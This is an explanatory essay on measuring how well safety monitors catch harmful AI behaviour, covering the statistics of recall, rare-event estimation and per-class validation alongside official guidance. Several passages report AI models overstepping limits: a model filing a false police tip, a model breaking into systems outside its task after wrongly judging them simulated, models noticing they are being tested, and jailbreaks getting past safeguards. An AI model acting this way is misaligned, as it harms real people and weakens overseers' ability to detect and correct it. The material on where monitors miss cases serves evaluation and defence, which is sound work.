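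The model submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

This harm is hard to recognise from the text alone because a false tip can read exactly like a genuine one. A monitor would need the context that the writer was an AI system in a test and could not have witnessed anything. Other monitors may also miss it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that blocks unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, but visiting websites was part of the task in this test.

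Fortune mentions one other case, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. If a monitor were tested on only these two cases and caught both, the lower bound on its recall would be only 22%. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Confirming that will take many more cases, most of which will probably have to be artificial.

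### Staged tests

A staged test puts a real model in an artificial situation where the harm is likely. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Even at the lower rate, a hundred runs would produce about 30 positive cases. These are fairly easy to label because the designers know in advance which actions are out of bounds.

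In the staged runs, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5 made the same statement and was wrong. Staged runs alone might therefore never test whether a monitor rejects that statement when it is false.

Designers also tend to leave the model few alternatives. In its earlier research on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic deliberately closed off every harmless way for models to reach their goals, and the models consistently chose harm over failure. By contrast, nothing forced Haiku 4.5 to send the false police tip. A set of staged cases like Anthropic's would contain many models with no harmless way to succeed, but none that did harm through carelessness. Anthropic's later case studies describe less obvious misbehaviour, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change. It presents these as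 concrete examples from which others can build measurements and safeguards.

The model may also realise that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of staged tests on Haiku 4.5 for this reason, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The tests were many variants of three core scenarios, including an attempted murder, and in all three the model often said that it was being tested. Even if the model had suspected nothing, a cautious developer would count the variants as only three cases. A monitor that caught all three would have a lower bound of 37% on its detection rate.

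Giving a model real internet access makes a test more realistic, but the model can then cause real harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access while it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A harm that is very rare across millions of transcripts can therefore be common in one setting. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

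### Generated transcripts

Developers can also have a language model write a transcript or continue a real one. To study the break-ins, Anthropic took records of the incidents, edited the text before chosen points and let the model continue from there. A second Claude model simulated the replies from the computers under attack.

This method can produce closely matched positive and negative cases. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were within the task's scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and never without it. Running a monitor on both the transcripts where the model stopped and those where it continued could test whether the monitor reacts to the harmful action or only to the setting.

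But the continuations all start from the same few incidents. They may also contain misbehaviour only because the earlier part of the transcript did. Anthropic notes that extra samples from the same points add little precision, because they are highly correlated.

Language models label most of these transcripts, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. That is a problem for measuring recall, which is an absolute rate.

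Suppose 100 transcripts are harmful, but the grader recognises only 80 of them. A monitor flags 72 of those 80 and two of the other 20. Its measured recall is 72 out of 80, or 90%, while its true recall is 74%. The measured figure is too high because the monitor and the grader miss many of the same cases. This is a particular risk when both are versions of the same model.

### How often a model misbehaves

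Rare-event estimation is about the model: how often does it misbehave? Recall is about the monitor: how much of the misbehaviour does it catch? A developer needs both to predict the number of missed incidents:

missed incidents = runs × rate of misbehaviour × (1 − recall)

If incidents occur once per million runs, ten million runs would contain ten incidents, and a monitor with 80% recall would miss two of them. Even an exact incident rate would not be enough to calculate the recall.

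Measuring a rate P directly to within about 10% takes about 100/P runs, or 100 million runs for a rate of one in a million. Two methods from 2026 are designed to need far fewer.

### SCARCE

SCARCE calculates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, start with an encoder that turns each case into a vector, plus labelled examples of failures and normal cases. From these they build a "ruler", a formula that scores how close a vector is to the failures. The estimate then proceeds in steps:

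1. Draw a batch of cases and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% exceed.
3. Make a new batch by randomly changing those top cases, and keep only changes that stay above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches the score that counts as failure, then count the share of failures in the last batch.

If 10% of the cases in each of the first four batches pass and 30% of those in the fifth fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. With 20,000 cases per batch, this estimate takes 100,000 cases. Measuring the rate directly to within 10% would take about 3.3 million.

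Wang and colleagues applied this to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One language model rewrote requests over 20 turns to get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers in Karne's test, judged the answers. An answer counted as a jailbreak if the judge gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. The encoder also used the judge's internal activity.

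The ruler did not separate jailbreaks cleanly from other answers, so a correction was necessary:

rate of jailbreaks = rate of high scores × precision / recall

Here precision and recall describe the ruler's high scores, not a safety monitor's alarms. If the ruler gave high scores to 4 in 100,000 answers, with 75% precision and 50% recall, the estimated rate would be 4 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 6 in 100,000.

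Measuring the ruler's precision and recall on one kind of jailbreak requires labelled examples of that kind. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% with a new correction based on labelled examples of that style. Two known cases of a harm are too few to calculate such a correction reliably.

For the original style of attack, the average error was 2.6%. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger. Jailbreaks were also not rare among the attacks, since 5% to 25% succeeded at each turn. Wang and colleagues got a low overall rate by multiplying the success rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that are rare even under attack.

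SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that, at 95% confidence and under the method's assumptions, its estimate is less than 20 times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate could be too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety.

The results depend heavily on the judge, Llama Guard. If it missed half of all jailbreaks, the true rate would be twice the estimate, but the reported error would not change, because the reference rates also come from Llama Guard. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, attacks contribute between 5 and 25 jailbreaks per 100,000 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 answers to harmless users would add another ten. Wang and colleagues assume that this contribution is negligible.

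### Iterative Unalignment

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, ask how often a model fails on one fixed prompt because of the randomness in its own output. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. Each output gets a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

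The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing outputs, divided by the number of outputs sampled.

Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, A with probability 8 in ten million and B with 2 in ten million, so the true rate is one in a million. The altered model produces A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 2 in a million. A sample of 100 outputs should contain about 40 A and 10 B, which gives an estimate of 50 × 2 / 100 in a million, or one in a million, matching the true rate.

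Suppose the altered model instead produces B half the time and A only once in 10,000 outputs. About 99% of samples of 100 would contain no A, so the typical estimate would be five times too low. In the remaining samples, a single A would make the estimate about 80 times too high. The altered model therefore has to raise the probability of every way of failing by a similar factor.

Yang and colleagues' method needs a yes-or-no test for the failure and a "surrogate", a smooth score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. Training repeats these steps:

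1. Sample outputs from the altered model.
2. Adjust its weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's word choices.
3. Strengthen the penalty if a few outputs carry most of the total weight, and relax it if the weights are even.

The final estimate comes from new samples drawn from the altered model. The penalty cannot reveal a kind of failure that the surrogate does not detect, so the estimate can look stable and still be far too low.

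Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was a particular token appearing, with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, on average 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. For a true rate of one in 100 million, that means between about one in 1.6 billion and one in 6 million. This is precise enough to separate very rare failures from moderately rare ones, but not to compare two similar models.

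These tests needed no judge model because a program can check whether a token appears. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true rates independently. Many real harms would need a judge, and its false alarms could greatly inflate the estimate. If the true rate were one in 100 million and the judge wrongly flagged one output in a million, the estimate would be about 100 times too high.

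The method is also limited to a fixed prompt. It could in principle estimate how often Haiku 4.5 would send a false tip from that police page, but not how often an agent comes across such a page.

The altered model could also supply test cases for a monitor. In the first example above, a monitor that flagged every A and no B would catch 80% of the failures by weight, which is its recall on the original model's failures. An unweighted count can be badly wrong if the altered model favours one way of failing. In the second example, B makes up nearly all the failures in the sample but only a fifth of the original model's failures.

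### When synthetic and real cases disagree

Suppose a monitor catches 190 of 200 synthetic cases (95%) but only three of the five real incidents on record. If the synthetic cases are treated as independent, the lower bound on the monitor's recall for such cases is about 92%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its recall on real incidents is 15% to 95%.

The monitor probably does worse on real incidents. If its recall were the same for both kinds of case, two or more of the 12 misses would fall among the five real incidents by chance only about 3% of the time. But the results don't show that its recall on real incidents is 60%, because catching three out of five is also compatible with a recall of 30% or 90%.

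Pooling the cases would give 193 out of 205, or 94%, and hide the problem. That figure depends almost entirely on how many synthetic cases the developer chose to make. With 2,000 synthetic cases and the same success rates, it would be 94.9%.

How the five incidents came to light can also bias the estimate of the monitor's recall. If the monitor's own alerts revealed some of them, the sample over-represents incidents it can catch, and its true recall may be lower than the estimate. If people noticed them only because the monitor had let harm through, the sample over-represents misses, and true recall may be higher.

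The developer should read the two missed transcripts and look for features that the synthetic cases lack, such as reasoning that explains the harm away. New synthetic cases with those features could improve the monitor. Once the developer has used the two incidents to write new cases, catching them no longer counts as independent evidence, so measuring the improvement on real harms would require new incidents.

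## Should a monitor be validated one harm at a time?

When a developer pools several harms into one recall figure, the score mostly reflects the class with the most test cases, just as 200 synthetic cases can outweigh five real incidents. The developer can instead validate the monitor separately for each harm class and mark a class as untested when it has too few cases. The record of smart-contract detectors gives good reason to do this, but those detectors analyze code, so applying the lesson to safety monitors is an inference.

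### What the developer would report

For each harm class, the developer would publish:

- the number of test positives, with real and synthetic cases counted separately
- recall and its lower confidence bound
- the false alarm load
- a verdict

Before the test, the developer sets a required recall, say 90%. A class passes if the lower bound on its recall is at least 90% and fails if the upper bound is below 90%. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If an inconclusive class has fewer than 29 positives, the developer marks it as untested, because it could not have passed even with a perfect score.

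The false alarm load is the number of false alarms that reviewers have to read. With a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.01% produces 100 false alarms a day. The loads add up across classes, so four classes with separate thresholds, each set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, could together flag up to 0.4%.

The closest published proposal is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI. It recommends that developers report safeguard performance by category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of deploying a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The proposal responds to the lack of an agreed way to judge safeguards, not to the experience with smart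 contracts.

### The case for separate results

The limits of small samples come from arithmetic, so they apply to monitors as much as to contract detectors. Even a few hundred cases can't rule out misses. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, calculates that a guard could catch 320 out of 320 harmful prompts and still have a true miss rate of up to 1.2%.

A good overall score can also hide a weak class in a working monitor. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector for instructions that attackers hide in documents an AI system will read. Its test had 311 malicious records, 342 safe ones and six suspicious ones. The detector recognised 99.4% of the malicious records but only one of the six suspicious ones (95% interval 3% to 56%). Those six make up less than 1% of the test, so they hardly affect overall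 accuracy, and the paper warns against relying on it for the suspicious class. The practical damage may be small because the detector labelled four of the five missed records as malicious, not safe.

A separate row for each class also makes gaps visible. DLVA's headline score didn't show how the detector would do on the bug classes its makers had dropped. A row marked "untested" would have shown the gap, as long as it contained no number that looked like a measurement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks a classifier that sorts incidents involving language models into categories. Nobody had measured the classifier's precision on one group of incidents, so the analysis started from a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely and averages 50%. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only the 50% could easily mistake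 it for a result.

### Four rules applied to one monitor

A hypothetical monitor shows how much the verdict depends on the validation rule. It covers four harm classes, and the required recall is 90%. The bounds on recall are exact and one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Harm class | Test positives | Missed | Recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 400 | 20 | 95% | 93% |
| Fraud | 120 | 12 | 90% | 84% |
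| Cyberattacks | 20 | 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 0 | 100% | 55% |
| All pooled | 545 | 36 | 93% | 91% |

The monitor passes with a pooled recall of 93%, and even the lower bound is above 90%. But nearly three quarters of the cases are harassment. If the monitor had missed all five requests about biological weapons, its pooled recall would still have been 92%.

Under the **recall per class** rule, the monitor fails on cyberattacks and passes on the other three classes. This rule finds the weak class but doesn't account for chance. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would miss four or more of 20 cases about one time in eight, so the failure on cyberattacks may be due to chance. Biological weapons have the highest recall in the table but the fewest cases.

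When the lower bound is applied to each class, only harassment passes. Fraud is inconclusive, although it has enough cases and would have passed with six misses or fewer. Cyberattacks and biological weapons count as untested. To pass, biological weapons need at least 24 more cases, all caught, and cyberattacks need at least 69 more because of the four misses so far. The developer has to fix the final number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the bound passes would raise the false-pass rate above 5%.

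**Partial pooling weighted by severity.** This rule pulls each class's recall towards the other classes and then takes an average in which severe harms count for more. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a suitable model, the beta-binomial, for AI evaluations with few trials. Suppose the developer treats the other classes as worth ten extra cases for each class, nine caught and one missed. The estimate for biological weapons is then

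(5 + 9) / (5 + 10) = 93%

and the estimate for cyberattacks rises from 80% to 83%. Harassment and fraud hardly move. With severity weights of 1 for harassment, 3 for fraud, 10 for cyberattacks and 100 for biological weapons, the weighted average is 92%, and the monitor passes.

That pass depends on what the developer assumed about the ten extra cases. If the developer had assumed that the monitor caught eight of them, the weighted average would have been 86% and the monitor would have failed. The three larger classes have recalls of 95%, 90% and 80%, so either assumption is defensible. Biological weapons carry 88% of the total weight, so the class with the fewest cases largely determines the result. Without partial pooling, the severity weights would have raised the score to 98%, because the monitor caught every biological weapons case it was tested on.

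| Rule | Harassment | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Whole monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Passes |
| Recall per class | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Lower bound per class | Passes | Inconclusive | Untested | Untested | Not shown to pass |
| Partial pooling weighted by severity | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Passes or fails, depending on the prior |

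Partial pooling works better with a lower bound than with an estimate. Under the first assumption, the lower bound on the weighted average is about 81%, so the monitor would not pass. NIST, the US standards agency, supports related statistical models. In its analysis of 22 language models, these often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But that analysis used public benchmarks, not harm classes with five cases.

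Severity weights are hard to set. Reviewers can grade how severe an unsafe response is, as in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), but those grades don't determine how many cases of fraud equal one biological weapon. Severity is probably more useful for setting the required recall in each class. A developer who required 99% recall for biological weapons would need at least 299 cases, so five would clearly be far too few.

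### Do results carry over between harms?

Unlike most contract detectors, a monitor that applies a written policy does not learn each harm from its own labelled examples. If it can interpret requests well enough to recognise fraud, it may also recognise cyberattacks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* likewise treats misuse detection as a general ability to tell harmful content from harmless, rather than a collection of separate tasks, and its benchmark, BELLS, combines the results into a single score.

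Some evidence suggests that a monitor's performance partly carries over to rules it wasn't trained on. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested three safety classifiers on a clause that two of them had never learned to enforce. Under this clause, an assistant breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, the two classifiers' recall was about twelve percentage points lower for the new clause than for the clauses they were trained on. Another classifier had a recall of 91% on the new clause from the start.

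So the two classifiers were still useful on the new clause, but a twelve-point difference is large enough to matter. If recall falls from 90% to 78%, the number of missed cases more than doubles. The test covered only one added clause. The two classifiers had also learned their policies in training, so a monitor that reads the policy each time it runs might do better.

Developers can check whether results carry over between classes on their own monitors by hiding the results for one well-tested class, predicting its recall from the other classes and comparing the prediction with the measured recall. For the invented monitor, they would predict a recall of 90% to 95% for cyberattacks from the results for harassment and fraud, but the measured recall is 80%. If such predictions were repeatedly close, five cases of a new harm plus the results for related harms would be much better evidence than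 five cases alone.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a more formal version, based on methods statisticians use to estimate figures for small districts. The method smooths the results for small groups and then scores the competing estimates, so evaluators can choose between them without a separate validation sample. But it relies on a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection, and red-teamers' attacks and recorded incidents are not probability samples.

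Unlike a fixed classifier, a monitor that reads a written policy can also vary in performance with the wording of its instructions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* suggests treating different prompt templates as a sample and estimating how much performance varies among them. For a monitor, this would mean testing several wordings of the same policy, since recall that is high with one wording might drop after the next edit.

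### The choice of harm classes

Any list of harms is partly arbitrary, and the verdicts depend on it. The developer of the invented monitor could split harassment into twenty types with 20 cases each, and each type would count as untested. Merging harassment with biological weapons would give a single class with 385 of 405 cases caught, or 95%, and the report would no longer show that biological weapons were untested.

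A classifier can confuse similar classes even when nobody is exploiting the borders between them. In the analysis of language-model incidents, the classifier confused attacks on vector stores, the databases an AI system searches for relevant text, with data and model poisoning, a separate category with a similar meaning. A monitor that flags a request for the wrong harm may still stop it, so the developer has to decide whether recall should count every harmful request flagged or only those flagged for the right harm. Any flag is enough for blocking, but naming the right harm matters when different specialists review the alarms.

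A longer list also makes it more likely that at least one class's recall bound is too high by chance. With four classes and a separate 95% bound for each, that probability can reach 20%. To keep it at 5% for the whole list, the developer has to use stricter bounds, which require more cases. Showing 90% recall with no misses takes 29 cases for a single class, 42 per class on a list of four, and 57 per class on a list of twenty. This increase is modest, and the bigger problem is that each class on a longer list has fewer cases to begin with.

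None of this makes a pooled figure better, because putting every harm in one class is also a choice of classes. A sensible list of classes separates harms that differ greatly in severity or call for different responses, and the developer publishes it before the test. Within each class, the developer can still list subtypes and their case counts without giving a verdict on the monitor for each one.

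### Attackers and new models

A confidence bound assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Smart-contract detectors have trouble with this when contracts come from a new source, and the problem is worse for monitors because people who misuse AI systems look for what the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and an attacker tries 20 unrelated wordings, at least one gets through 64% of the time. But the first attempt has a 95% chance of raising an alarm, so the result depends heavily on whether the company acts on alarms before the attacker succeeds.

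In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, rather than recall. In their example, a hypothetical developer hires red-teamers to estimate this effort, then uses a quantitative model to convert it into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards deter. The developer keeps updating that estimate after release. For deliberate misuse, it is probably closer to what a developer needs to know than recall on a fixed test.

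But effort can also differ between harms. If red-teamers need a hundred hours to get help with chemical weapons and two hours for biological ones, an average would hide how much easier the biological route is. A measure of effort can therefore supplement a separate report for each harm class but not replace it.

Updates can also invalidate a pass. As Karne's fine-tuning results showed, even changing the harmless training examples can make a monitor lose most of its recall. Deliberate repairs are unreliable too. *Regime-Conditional Verification* reports 79 repairs to a monitoring probe, which used a median of 600 labels each, and recall on held-out cases improved in only 44 of them. A verdict should therefore include the date and the versions of both the monitor and the protected model.

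### When the cases do not exist

For some harms, a developer cannot collect 29 realistic cases. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that imitating malicious actors realistically can be dangerous or unethical, and that few organisations have the expertise to assess chemical and biological risks. Synthetic cases help, but a bound calculated from them applies only to cases like them. If every class had to pass before release, developers might test these classes with easy synthetic cases, which would be worse than leaving them untested.

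The proposal does not need such a rule. "Untested" describes the evidence, and a developer can still release the model for other reasons, for example because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because only vetted users have access. But the developer would have to defend those reasons without citing the monitor's overall recall. In the invented example, this would shift attention from the 93% to whether anything besides the monitor prevents the model from helping with biological weapons.

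Publishing the gaps could also help attackers choose where to try first, which is a serious objection to a fully public table. NIST suggests that developers share details of their safeguards only to the extent that doing so doesn't make them ineffective. A developer could give the full table to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish a shorter version, as long as it doesn't present a pooled recall as if it covered every harm.

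### Deciding what counts as harm

A researcher can often confirm a contract bug by running an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and checking whether the money moves, but deciding whether an AI's response is harmful usually takes judgement. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, human reviewers rated responses as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. The developer's choice of which ratings count as harmful changes both the number of positive cases and the recall, and a confidence bound doesn't account for that choice. If a monitor flags 19 of 20 unsafe responses and 6 of 15 borderline unsafe ones, its recall is 95% on the first group alone and 71% on both together.

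The contrast with smart contracts is only partial. Many contract labels also come from people reading code, and the merged collection of di Angelo and Salzer contained hundreds of conflicts. Some harms by AI agents also leave traces that a program or a person can check, such as a deleted file or a sent message. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) sorts its test cases into successful attacks, failed attacks and ordinary tasks with no attack. It measures recall only on successful attacks and uses the other two groups to measure precision. The same division could apply to any harm class whose outcomes someone can verify.

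For harms that remain a matter of judgement, the developer can report recall separately for clear and borderline cases. This makes the samples smaller again, but it distinguishes a monitor that misses clear cases from one that disagrees with reviewers about borderline ones.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU comes closest to asking for evidence by harm class. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies to analyse each systemic risk they identify and to decide whether it is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing. They must always include four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also test their safeguards, including against attackers, and must test them more thoroughly the more they rely on them to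 justify accepting a risk.

But the Code's safety chapter sets no minimum recall or number of test cases for a monitor. It accepts qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate". It also treats the four kinds of weapon as a single risk. A pooled figure like the one Anthropic published for its classifiers would fit that category but could hide a weakness on biological weapons. The Code is voluntary, although companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

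NIST's draft on misuse risk, also voluntary, is organised around threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, for what and how. It recommends assessing the risk for each profile, gathering evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, and periodically testing the systems that detect misuse. It also warns that a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence about its performance on another, even when the two seem related. Although this warning is about model capabilities, it is a reason for caution in assuming that a monitor validated on one harm will catch another. The draft's recommended practices do not include measuring a monitor's recall for each profile.

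In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating the requirements their safeguards must meet, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence, planning regular reassessments, and justifying the conclusion that all this is enough. A requirement can be specific to one harm, such as preventing users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. A developer who followed the steps for each requirement would produce something close to a report by harm class, but the summary does not require results in that form.

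Guidance on the statistics is more explicit but does not yet cover monitors. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, recommends measuring the components of a capability separately and considering whether a test has enough items. Both would suit monitors, but the document excludes safeguard testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft with a similarly limited scope and says that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow.

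Safety benchmarks for the Code's four risks are also still in development, according to the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, which recommends reserving the more costly safety evaluations for some models. If a regulator demanded a lower bound for every harm today, there would often be no accepted set of cases on which to calculate it. But the regulator could already ask developers for the number of test positives in each class.
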